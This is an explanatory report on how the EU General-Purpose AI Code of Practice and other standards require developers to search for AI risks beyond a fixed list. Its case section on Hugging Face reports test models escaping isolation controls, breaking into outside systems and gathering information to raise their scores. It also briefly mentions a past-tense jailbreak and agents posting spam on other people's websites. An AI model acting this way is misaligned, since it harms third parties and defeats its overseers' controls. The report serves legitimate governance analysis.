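# Open-ended risk identification duties in AI risk management codes and standards

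## Identifying risks before they are on a list

Open-ended risk identification means searching for serious risks without limiting the results to a predetermined list. In AI safety, it accompanies the more familiar practice of testing a model for dangers already named in a rule or company policy, such as help with building a biological weapon. Some codes and standards now call for developers of advanced AI to do both. The most specific is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") commits signatories to assess four named risks and to look for others.

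Most of the vocabulary comes from industrial safety, and it is easiest to learn on a machine.

### Hazard, risk and the order of the steps

A hydraulic press in a metal workshop shapes sheet steel with a heavy ram. The ram is a hazard, which PLC Academy's *Risk Assessment Example with ISO 12100*, a guide to the international standard on machine safety, defines as "a potential source of harm". Risk, by contrast, combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition comes from the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law behind the Code, and the Code relies on it in the text given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The same ram therefore poses a large risk on an open bench and a small one behind a locked gate.

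The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more widely in ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the notes reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, this effect can be welcome or unwelcome, so a company could count an unexpectedly popular product as a risk. The rules on dangerous AI models use the narrower definition.

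In the same standard, ISO (2018) defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. The term covers hazards such as the ram, but also a worn guard, a tired operator and a bonus for fast work, none of which would crush a hand alone. A risk scenario links risk sources in a chain of events. For example, the sheet jams, the operator lifts the guard to free it, and a colleague who cannot see him presses the pedal. One press has many scenarios, which call for different remedies.

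Risk management then proceeds in a fixed order. The first step is identification, which James Cook University's *Module 3. Risk management process by life cycle phase*, summarising the ISO standard, describes as finding, recognising and describing risks. At the press, somebody reads the accident records, talks to the operators, watches a shift and writes down what could go wrong. Analysis then estimates how likely and how severe each listed risk is, and evaluation compares the result with a criterion for acceptable risk. Treatment deals with the risks that don't meet the criterion. WorkSafe Tasmania's *4 steps to manage hazards and risk* ranks removing the hazard first among treatments and giving the worker protective equipment last.

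The steps of risk management come in the same order across these fields, though their labels vary a little. Machine designers use the terms "risk estimation" and "risk reduction", as iTeh Standards' *ISO 12100:2010* shows. Under the Code, signatories identify risks, analyse them, determine whether they are acceptable and, if not, mitigate them and start again from identification.

### Why a missed risk stays missed

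Suppose a press holds pressure in its hydraulic lines after somebody switches off the power, and the risk assessment omits this because everybody pictured the press at work rather than being cleaned. Nobody then estimates the chance that the cleaner gets hurt, asks whether that chance is acceptable, or fits a valve to release the pressure. As PLC Academy puts it, the later steps "cannot deal with a hazard that was never identified", and the textbook chapter *Risk Identification* concludes more generally that failure at this point undermines the whole process, however good the other parts are.

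If a risk is underestimated in a later step, reviewers can question the estimate or new accident data can correct it, but if the risk was never identified, reviewers have no estimate to question.

A few risk treatments work even against hazards that nobody listed. An emergency stop button protects people in situations its designer never imagined, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that several organisational safeguards for AI can reduce some unexpected risks. But no one can judge whether a general safeguard is strong enough against a risk that no one has described. Monitoring or an accident may also reveal a missing hazard, which helps, but someone then has to repeat the first step of identifying risks, possibly after a person has been injured.

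A longer list of risks is not always better. *Risk Identification* warns against trying to find every possible risk, since the skill lies in finding the right ones and describing them at a level that suits analysis. A team with four hundred vague entries may study none of them properly. An open-ended search can therefore fail because the team misses important risks or because it lists so many that the important ones get too little attention.

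### A product without a fixed purpose

The engineer at the press has an advantage because the designer sets the machine's limits before anyone looks for hazards. These limits cover how long its parts should last, how often it needs maintenance and cleaning, and what happens to it from installation to disposal. The search for hazards can then stay within them. Cleaning was on the list of things to consider, so the cleaner's accident was a failure to use the limits well.

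A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits. It can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images, programming or operating a computer, whereas older software served one function. This is because developers train the model on examples instead of writing instructions for each task. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers feed a network of simple connected units an immense number of examples, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections until the network makes fewer mistakes at some simple objective, such as predicting the next word. More training then makes the model useful and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Developers discover some of the resulting abilities afterwards, by trying the model out, and they cannot always predict which behaviours a new round of training will produce.

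Other people then change the product. A customer may train the model further for a specialised task, connect it to a database, or add software that lets it plan and act over many steps. A hazard can arise from a combination of these that does not exist in any laboratory. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so the developer sees only part of what happens to its model.

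Bengio and colleagues report two findings that illustrate what a list of known harms can miss. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers found that they could get around a model's safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In both cases, a familiar kind of harm, such as bad medical advice, had an unfamiliar source, which was a friendly tone in the first case and a verb form in the second. It is hard to see how anyone would have found either source by working through a list of harms.

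Tests before release cannot reveal every way a model might fail, because the model will have too many uses and users. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) write in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, that the capabilities, generality and depth of deployment of the most advanced AI may create major risks that are "difficult to fully anticipate or constrain in advance".

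### How safety work came to centre on a few dangers

Faced with a product of this kind, developers organised much of their safety work around a short list. From 2023 several of them began to publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how a company will identify and limit severe risks from its best models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish one, and in 2025 a dozen companies issued or revised theirs. By the count of Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks concentrate on the following:

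- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the fear is that a model helps people who could not otherwise build one;
- cyberattack, including automated discovery of weaknesses in software;
- advanced autonomous behaviour, which could end in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Several developers added harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs and actions of large numbers of people or a few powerful ones. A minority of frameworks also cover risks such as discrimination at scale or the sexual exploitation of children. The Code names a similar set of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

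For each danger, a framework usually sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must take specified action. To set a threshold, the developer starts with a scenario, such as a person without scientific training who wants to make a pathogen. It then identifies the model ability that would make the decisive difference to that person, devises tests for it, decides what result would count as reaching the threshold, and attaches safeguards to that result. The developer has then made an "if-then commitment". In this example, if the model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, then the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use.

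OpenAI's 2025 framework had two capability levels. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company then had to have safeguards in place. It reached "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and development then had to stop until the safeguards met a stricter standard.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that criteria set beforehand prevent a company from relaxing its tolerance for risk just as a release approaches. Thresholds also led several developers to strengthen safeguards in 2025, when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one. Qiao and colleagues recommend thresholds for cases where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse.

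For its four named risks, the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk a signatory identifies, it may use a different criterion if capability tiers do not suit the risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. This exception seems sensible because some harms depend less on what a model can do than on how many people use it and for what.

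### The gap, and the duty meant to fill it

Developers can set a threshold only after somebody has described the danger, because they need a scenario to decide which ability to measure. A model can therefore stay below every threshold its developer has set and still pose a serious risk that none of the tests address. The developer would have kept all its if-then commitments, because none of their conditions concerned that risk.

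Developers do not always make up for this by searching more widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of these policies, gives one developer's framework 7% for identifying unknown risks. The framework provided for red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave, but they looked within categories chosen beforehand (harmful, biased or disallowed outputs). The raters wanted a commitment to a process that could find new areas of risk, or new ways for a known area to become dangerous. Such a score measures what a company has written down, and its staff may explore more freely than the document requires. But without a written commitment, people outside the company have little reason to count on them doing so.

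The duty of open-ended identification is meant to fill this gap. In CSET's account of the Code, developers must always assess the four named risks and must also identify other large-scale risks that their models might pose to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Any risk they find goes through the same remaining steps as a named risk. If they find none, those steps cover only the four named risks, whether the search was thorough or perfunctory. The duty's effect therefore depends largely on how developers search and whether anyone else can judge how well they did it.

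### Who is involved, and what binds them

Developers build the models, place them on the market and have the duty to identify their risks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU. Standards bodies, such as ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publish general risk management procedures that organisations can adopt. Outside raters are independent groups that score developers' safety frameworks against criteria they set themselves.

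Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Published on 10 July 2025, the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) states that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. A developer that does not use the Code must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign.

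That chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 developers, but warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission revised it.

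The Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

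The European Commission (2025) said it would focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A signatory that tests carefully for the four named risks but doesn't look for others has met only part of its commitment.

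## What makes a risk unlisted

Signatories of the Code have to look beyond the four named risks, but a risk can be missing from a list for very different reasons. A developer that overlooks a widely discussed danger has failed in a way that a developer surprised by a new scientific discovery has not. People tend to call both dangers "unknown risks", a phrase that covers at least four situations:

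- An omitted risk is one that people have already described but that is absent from the list in question. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a familiar worry, for example, but it is not one of the Code's four specified risks.
- A new route leads to a listed kind of harm in a way that nobody planned for. The list for the hydraulic press, for example, may include crushed hands and still leave out the accident to the cleaner.
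- An undescribed risk is a kind of harm that nobody has yet put into words, although a competent team could find it now if it looked.
- An unforeseeable risk is one that nobody could find with present knowledge. If the press's coolant gave off a vapour that caused a disease medicine could not yet recognise, no inspection of the workshop would reveal it.

Undescribed risks are the hardest to illustrate, because any example has already been described. A recent case comes close. In September 2026 OpenAI reviewed what its models had done online during training and testing, and reported some behaviour that "falls outside traditional security categories", according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The company coined the name "agent spam" for one type, in which AI agents post material on other people's websites, where it may alter existing information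 and somebody has to clean it up. OpenAI found this by reviewing past activity, so an earlier review might have found it sooner. Agent spam seems to be more of a nuisance than a large-scale risk so far, but a new category of risk could well begin this way.

### What a developer could reasonably foresee

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk helps to decide which of these risks a developer should answer for. The definition, as reproduced in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), requires a significant impact on the EU market, due either to the models' reach or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's glossary does not define "reasonably foreseeable".

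Foreseeability has a long history in negligence law, where courts ask roughly what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. Defendants who didn't know about a risk are not excused if ordinary care would have revealed it. A developer can see unreleased models, test records and users' complaints that outsiders cannot, so it can foresee more than they can. Signatories of the Code also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, so a harm that would require a somewhat better model than today's can already be foreseeable.

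Safety standards use the same idea. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that these standards direct organisations to identify reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations and events as well as hazards. It also finds that methods for anticipating misuse of the most advanced models are immature, since what a model can do depends on the user's instructions, the tools it has and the software around it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. This weakens any test based on what a competent developer would do, because common practice sets a low bar if few developers search well. The Code partly avoids this problem by often expecting signatories to use the "state of the art", which its glossary places beyond already accepted best practice.

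Omitted risks fall most clearly within a duty to search, because finding them mainly requires reading. But the literature on AI contains a lot of speculation, and a harm does not become reasonably foreseeable just because a paper describes it. It makes more sense to expect developers to consider such risks and give a reason for any they drop.

The duty also covers new routes to harm that a competent team could have imagined or found by testing. Under the Code, much of this work comes after a signatory has identified a risk, when it must write scenarios for how that risk could lead to harm. This requirement also applies to the four specified risks, so a signatory that has named cyber offence must still work out how it could cause harm. Risks that no one has described belong within the duty too, though a supervisor will find it harder to judge whether a developer should have found one, because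 there is no existing description to check against.

Unforeseeable risks fall outside any duty to search. Nobody can comply with a duty to find risks that cannot be foreseen with present knowledge, and a supervisor could not use it to tell careful developers from careless ones, since neither would find any. A legislature could still make developers pay for unforeseeable harm, and may have good reasons to do so, but this would not help anyone decide where to look for risks.

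The risks a developer must assess change as people learn more. The Act's definition covers actual effects as well as foreseeable ones, so once an unexpected harm has occurred, a developer cannot justify leaving it out of the next assessment by saying that nobody expected it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing unreleased models when they found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they are not publishing their methods.

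Under the Code's wording, this looks like the listed risk of cyber offence. That category covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including through automated discovery of vulnerabilities. A mathematical flaw in encryption is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and an attacker who could exploit one might threaten many systems at once.

A typical cyber test follows a different route, however. It might give a model some software and measure whether the model can find and exploit a fault. Finding a weakness in the mathematics is closer to research in number theory or algebra, and a developer could not safely infer a model's ability to do that from its score on a cyber test. The remedy also differs, because a weak algorithm may have to be replaced in every system that relies on it, whereas a software company can often correct a faulty program with an update. Anthropic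 and OpenAI had expected their own move to newer cryptography to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Restricting access to the model also gives less protection than usual, because anyone who learns the method may no longer need the model.

This is therefore best described as a new route within a listed category, and by December that route was foreseeable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used one of the company's models to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the results gave developers good reason to expect that a stronger model might get further. Both companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities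 before release, so they found the weaknesses partly because they were looking in the right area.

A developer could have foreseen that models would find weaknesses, but nobody could have named the particular ones in advance. Similarly, negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not its exact details. A duty to search for risks can hardly require developers to foresee more than the kind of harm.

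### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running routine tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models obtained information that helped them score higher, and that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

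It is not obvious which listed risk this was. The Code's description of cyber offence is mostly about models that make attacks easier for malicious people, and nobody had asked these models to attack Hugging Face. Loss of control seems a better fit, and Booth writes that observers called the event the first real-world case of it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

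Either way, a test for one listed danger had produced an instance of another by an unplanned route. OpenAI had also turned off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. People who think of testing as a way to find hazards may easily forget that it can also create them.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the route was foreseeable. They point out that an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission on 26 May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after which staff advised that the test did not need to stop. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI has conceded part of the point, admitting that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early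 signals could have triggered an earlier response (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

By late June, at least, the route seems to have been foreseeable, though hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Reaching the internet without permission is some way short of breaking into another company, but these models were being tested on their ability to break into systems, so the remaining step was not large. OpenAI's staff had the evidence and considered whether to stop one test because of it. They could also have asked whether it revealed a risk that the company had not yet assessed.

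The case also shows that an unprecedented event can be foreseeable. For years before there was an incident to record in a database, researchers had worried about models escaping control.

### Concentration of power

Another worry is that advanced AI could help a small group, such as a company's leaders or a faction in a government, gain power that nobody else can check. Those who seize or abuse power normally need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these people, their refusal would matter less.

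People have already discussed this possibility at length, but it is still unlisted because it is neither one of the Code's four specified risks nor one of the dangers most safety frameworks focus on.

The Code mentions this risk in an appendix, among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list of possible systemic risks. A signatory therefore cannot plausibly claim that it was unaware of the risk. But if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, it does not have to write scenarios, run tests or set a criterion for acceptable risk.

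Tests for the four specified risks would cover little of the risk from concentration of power. Harmful manipulation does overlap with this risk, since manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of important decision-makers. Loss of control covers very little of it, because the danger comes from people who do control the model. A model that always obeyed its operators might pass every test for loss of control and be more useful to someone trying to seize power.

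Ziosi and colleagues note that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Concentration of power appears to be another such risk, because it depends heavily on who has access to the most capable systems and who can overrule them. Searching seriously for this risk is also awkward for the developer, because it would have to consider its own management as a possible source.

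### Whether the distinction is only verbal

All three answers depend on how broad the categories are. The Code has a very broad set that covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits one of these. The four specified risks are narrower, and a single test is narrower still.

| Case | The Code's five broad types | The Code's four specified risks | A test of whether a model can exploit faulty software |
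|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Listed | Listed, as cyber offence | Unlisted |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Listed | Listed, probably as loss of control | Unlisted, although such a test was the setting |
| Concentration of power | Listed | Unlisted, apart from some overlap with manipulation | Unlisted |

A critic could conclude that the distinction between listed and unlisted risks is only a matter of wording. Anyone can turn an unlisted risk into a listed one by describing it more generally, and the harm is the same either way. A developer could then choose the description that suited it, claiming either that a broad heading already covered an awkward new risk or that the risk fell outside a narrow heading and was somebody else's concern.

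Risk categories matter in practice because they affect which tests a developer runs. Under the Code, signatories write scenarios for each risk they identify and choose evaluation methods that suit it, and evaluators need relevant knowledge of that risk. If every scenario under cyber offence involves a criminal looking for software faults, the developer will recruit security engineers and give the model software to attack. A cryptographer would design a different test, but the developer has no particular reason to employ one until a scenario mentions the mathematics of cryptography.

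A broad category can hide a route to harm that the developer hasn't examined. The developer can truthfully report that it has assessed cyber offence, and a reader may assume that this includes cryptography. Ziosi and colleagues see a related weakness in companies' safety frameworks, which focus on what models can do and how they tend to behave. The frameworks are less systematic about how people deploy a model and what they connect it to, which Ziosi and colleagues warn can obscure how those choices affect the risk.

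Labels also affect investigations after an incident. Nguyen and colleagues object to describing the agents in the Hugging Face case as "rogue" or "misaligned", because an inquiry that starts from the models' behaviour may neglect the managers who decided how to run the tests. They prefer to treat the event as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards. This view has some merit, but the models' behaviour matters as well, and OpenAI plans both to tighten security for its research systems and to change how it trains models. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they have changed their risk assessment in response to recent incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company that classed such an incident purely as a security breach would probably have less to change in its risk assessment.

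A supervisor can avoid most disputes over wording by asking the developer for the scenario that described the route to harm and the test that could have revealed it. If the developer has neither, the risk was in practice unlisted, whatever heading it might have come under.

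## What the EU Code of Practice requires

Signatories of the Code look for unlisted risks under Measure 2.1, which is about half a page long. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the measure into two parts. The first requires signatories to include the four specified risks. The second sets out a process for finding other systemic risks, in which signatories list candidates, analyse them and decide which are systemic.

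A signatory must identify all four specified risks for every model the chapter covers, even if it believes the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon. It can make that argument later, when it estimates how large the risk is. The Code also lets signatories match the depth of their work to the size of the risk, so a small risk may need much less testing than a large one.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot, an omitted risk in the sense described earlier, is a useful example of the process because the Code includes "public mental health" in its examples of areas where systemic risks may arise. Bengio and colleagues describe such dependence as a mixture of intense emotional need, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will power the developer's own chatbot, which has a realistic voice and a long memory of past conversations. Other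 companies will build the model into companion apps, in which the AI plays a friend or partner.

### Compiling the candidates

A candidate is any risk that "could stem from the model and be systemic". The word "could" makes this a low threshold, because the signatory decides only later whether the risk is systemic. Signatories start from the Code's five broad types of risk, and an appendix gives more concrete examples. These include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to public mental health.

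Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile the list, but it is unclear whether they must include every one. The Code usually uses "will" to state a requirement, yet signatories could draw on the examples without using them all. A sensible reading is that they must consider each example and can leave out those that could not plausibly arise from their model. The developer here could not leave out mental health on that ground, because it expects people to hold long personal conversations with its chatbot.

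Signatories must also take account of three kinds of information. The first is information that doesn't concern any particular model, which Measure 3.1 suggests gathering through, for example, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, and surveys or interviews with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. The second is what signatories know about their own model and similar ones, including reports of serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it, and other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

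A literature review would quickly identify emotional dependence as a risk. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites research in which users of AI companions formed attachments comparable to human relationships and reported significant distress when the AI's behaviour changed. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from Virginia's legislative staff, mentions emotional dependence, delusions and suicide among the harms that journalists and researchers have begun to document. It also cites a survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots.

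According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of users active in a given week. At that rate, a service with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 people showing such signs. Possible attachment is not the same as dependence, let alone harm, but the figure is more than enough to put the risk on a list of potentially systemic risks.

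Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions in November 2026 as a possible subject for its advice. Measure 2.1 does not name the Forum among the bodies whose information signatories must consider, so this discussion adds little to the developer's duty. A public warning from the AI Office would add more, because the developer would have to consider it.

### Deciding which candidates are systemic

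The signatory now has to narrow the list. It does so with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, from which the Code derives three essential characteristics:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach or from their actual or foreseeable harms.
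- The impact can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

A risk has to meet all three conditions. For example, a leak from the developer's payroll system might hurt many people, but it is unrelated to what the developer's models can do. A model that occasionally misjudges the tone of a joke has no significant impact. If a fault arises only because one customer retrained the model in an unusual way, it may seriously harm that customer's users, but the harm will not spread to other customers' users.

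The Code adds six contributing characteristics, though a risk need not have any of them. They include whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, how quickly it could cause harm, and how hard the harm would be to reverse. The Code also gives a long list of possible sources of risk, covering what models can do, how they tend to behave, and the circumstances in which people use them. Signatories use both lists to analyse each candidate risk before deciding whether it is systemic.

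For emotional dependence, the analysis would be fairly worrying. The relevant sources of risk include a model's ability to persuade, its number of users and the vulnerability of the people it talks to. The risk grows with the number of users, and it could cause harm quickly, because an update that changes the chatbot's personality might reach every attached user on the same day. Significant impact seems plausible at the scale of a popular chatbot, and the harm could spread through the companion apps, since they would all inherit the model's manner.

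One characteristic, being specific to high-impact capabilities, is difficult to apply to dependence. People grew attached to chatbots long before the current models existed, beginning with ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s. The developer could argue that a much weaker model in a companion app would make people just as dependent, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models.

This argument has some support from the Code's chairs and vice-chairs. When the Code came out, they asked the Commission, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, to say that the Act's systemic-risk obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The structure of the appendix also supports the argument, because it lists a risk's growth with a model's capabilities as only a contributing characteristic. Being specific to high-impact capabilities therefore presumably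 means something more.

Several of the systemic risks that the Code specifies, such as cyberattacks and manipulation of the public, existed well before capable AI models, so "specific" can hardly mean that the harm must be impossible without an advanced model. The Code explains that cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. By analogy, emotional dependence would count if the most advanced models made it substantially more common or more severe than weaker models do.

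The second reading seems more convincing because it fits the specified risks the Code lists. It also replaces a dispute about wording with a question the developer can investigate. The developer could compare how people respond to the new model, which has voice and memory, and to an older one that has neither. If people became no more dependent on the new model than on the older one, the developer would have a defensible reason to drop the risk.

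### Good and bad reasons for dropping a risk

This decision is the main point at which the Code lets a signatory drop emotional dependence as a risk. The signatory could also drop it because its impact would be low, for instance if it sold the model only to engineering firms and had good reason to expect that nobody would use it for companionship. Several other reasons would not justify dropping it.

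The developer could not drop the risk just because it is not one of the four specified risks, since the process exists to find risks outside that list. It also could not drop the risk on the grounds that the harm would occur in other companies' apps. Signatories recognise in the Code that they should consider the software into which others may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Existing safeguards are also a poor reason to drop the risk. If the chatbot reminds users to take breaks, that may make the risk acceptable, but the reminders matter at a later step, because the Code's glossary generally takes "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards.

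Weak evidence is a poor excuse for leaving out a risk, because signatories recognise in a recital on the precautionary principle that precaution is particularly important where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". Research on chatbots and mental health is at this early stage, with small samples and no long-term studies, as Bengio and colleagues note. In the same recital, signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends, so a developer that expects companion apps to grow quickly has to consider next year's users as well as this year's.

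The recital helps interpret the Code's measures but does not add one, so it cannot make a risk systemic if one of the essential characteristics is clearly absent. It is most useful when the developer does not know whether a characteristic is present. For example, the lack of a long-term study is a reason to investigate dependence further.

The Code requires signatories to consider risks to public mental health, but they must mitigate such a risk only if they have identified it as systemic and found it unacceptable. Some commentators make this duty sound more definite. Tech Policy Press quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that providers of the most successful chatbots must assess and mitigate risks, "including those posed to public mental health". The Future of Life Institute is more careful in its guide to AI therapy, writing that systemic risks "may include"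 risks to public mental health.

Even if a developer drops the risk for a good reason, the Commission could disagree about whether the risk was systemic, since the Code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. The developer also has to describe its identification process in the Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to ask about it.

### What happens to an identified risk

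If the comparison shows that voice and memory make people more dependent, and the developer identifies this dependence as a systemic risk, the Code then treats it almost like a specified risk.

| Requirement | Specified risk | Other risk identified as systemic | Dropped candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluations, including open-ended testing | Yes | Yes | No |
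| Estimate of probability and severity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criterion for acceptable risk | Tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or another criterion if tiers do not suit the risk | No |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Yes | Only if the risk has tiers | No |
| Independent external evaluators | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, with the same exceptions | No |

Under Measure 2.2, the developer first writes scenarios, choosing any appropriate number and level of detail. One scenario might involve a lonely man who talks to a companion app every night. The model has learned that users respond well to affection, so it is very affectionate towards him. He stops seeing his friends, and when an update makes the app more reserved, he falls into a crisis. Another might involve a teenager who asks the chatbot for advice on everything and gradually loses confidence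 in her own judgement. These scenarios need different tests and probably different safeguards.

Under Measure 3.2, the developer then evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The test setup has to match the way people are likely to use the model, so it should include the voice, memory and kind of instructions a companion app would supply. The evaluation team would need psychologists as well as engineers.

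The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but users may take months to become dependent on a model. The developer could instead test for warning signs, such as whether the model discourages users from seeing friends or makes them feel guilty for ending a conversation. It would then need to monitor the model after release to learn whether these signs predict real harm. Measure 3.5 suggests methods that would help, including user feedback, regular discussions with affected groups and privacy-protecting analysis of usage records.

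Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, which can be a number or a label such as "moderate". A rough numerical estimate could multiply the number of weekly users by the share who show signs of heightened attachment, and then by the share of those who suffer serious harm as a result. With 100 million weekly users and OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, 150,000 people would show signs of heightened attachment. If 1% of them suffered serious harm, that would be 1,500 people, or 150 if the share were 0.1%. Nobody seems to know this last share with any confidence, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it shows that this share is what the developer most needs to find out.

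### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to set a criterion for acceptable risk. Emotional dependence qualifies for the exception to capability tiers described earlier, so the developer can base the criterion on how people use the model. The criterion might be that heavy users of the new model show no more signs of dependence than heavy users of the previous one.

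This freedom lets the developer decide how much dependence is too much. The criterion in the example would also accept any harm the previous model was already causing. The Code partly guards against criteria chosen for convenience by requiring signatories to justify them in their safety frameworks and add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. Signatories must also judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and whether the model's overall systemic risk is.

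If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, and then repeat identification, analysis and acceptance, before it proceeds. The measures may include restricting or delaying the release and adding safeguards. Repeating identification is useful even when the developer already knows which risk it is trying to reduce, because safeguards can cause harm of their own. For example, if the developer trained the model to be less affectionate, people who were already attached to it might suffer from the sudden change.

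Signatories also need independent external evaluators for each systemic risk, including risks they identified themselves. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk, but the signatory must still carry out risk identification and foresee no materially different scenario for the new model. The second applies if the signatory searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot find anyone qualified. It may then proceed without external evaluators but must treat their absence as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

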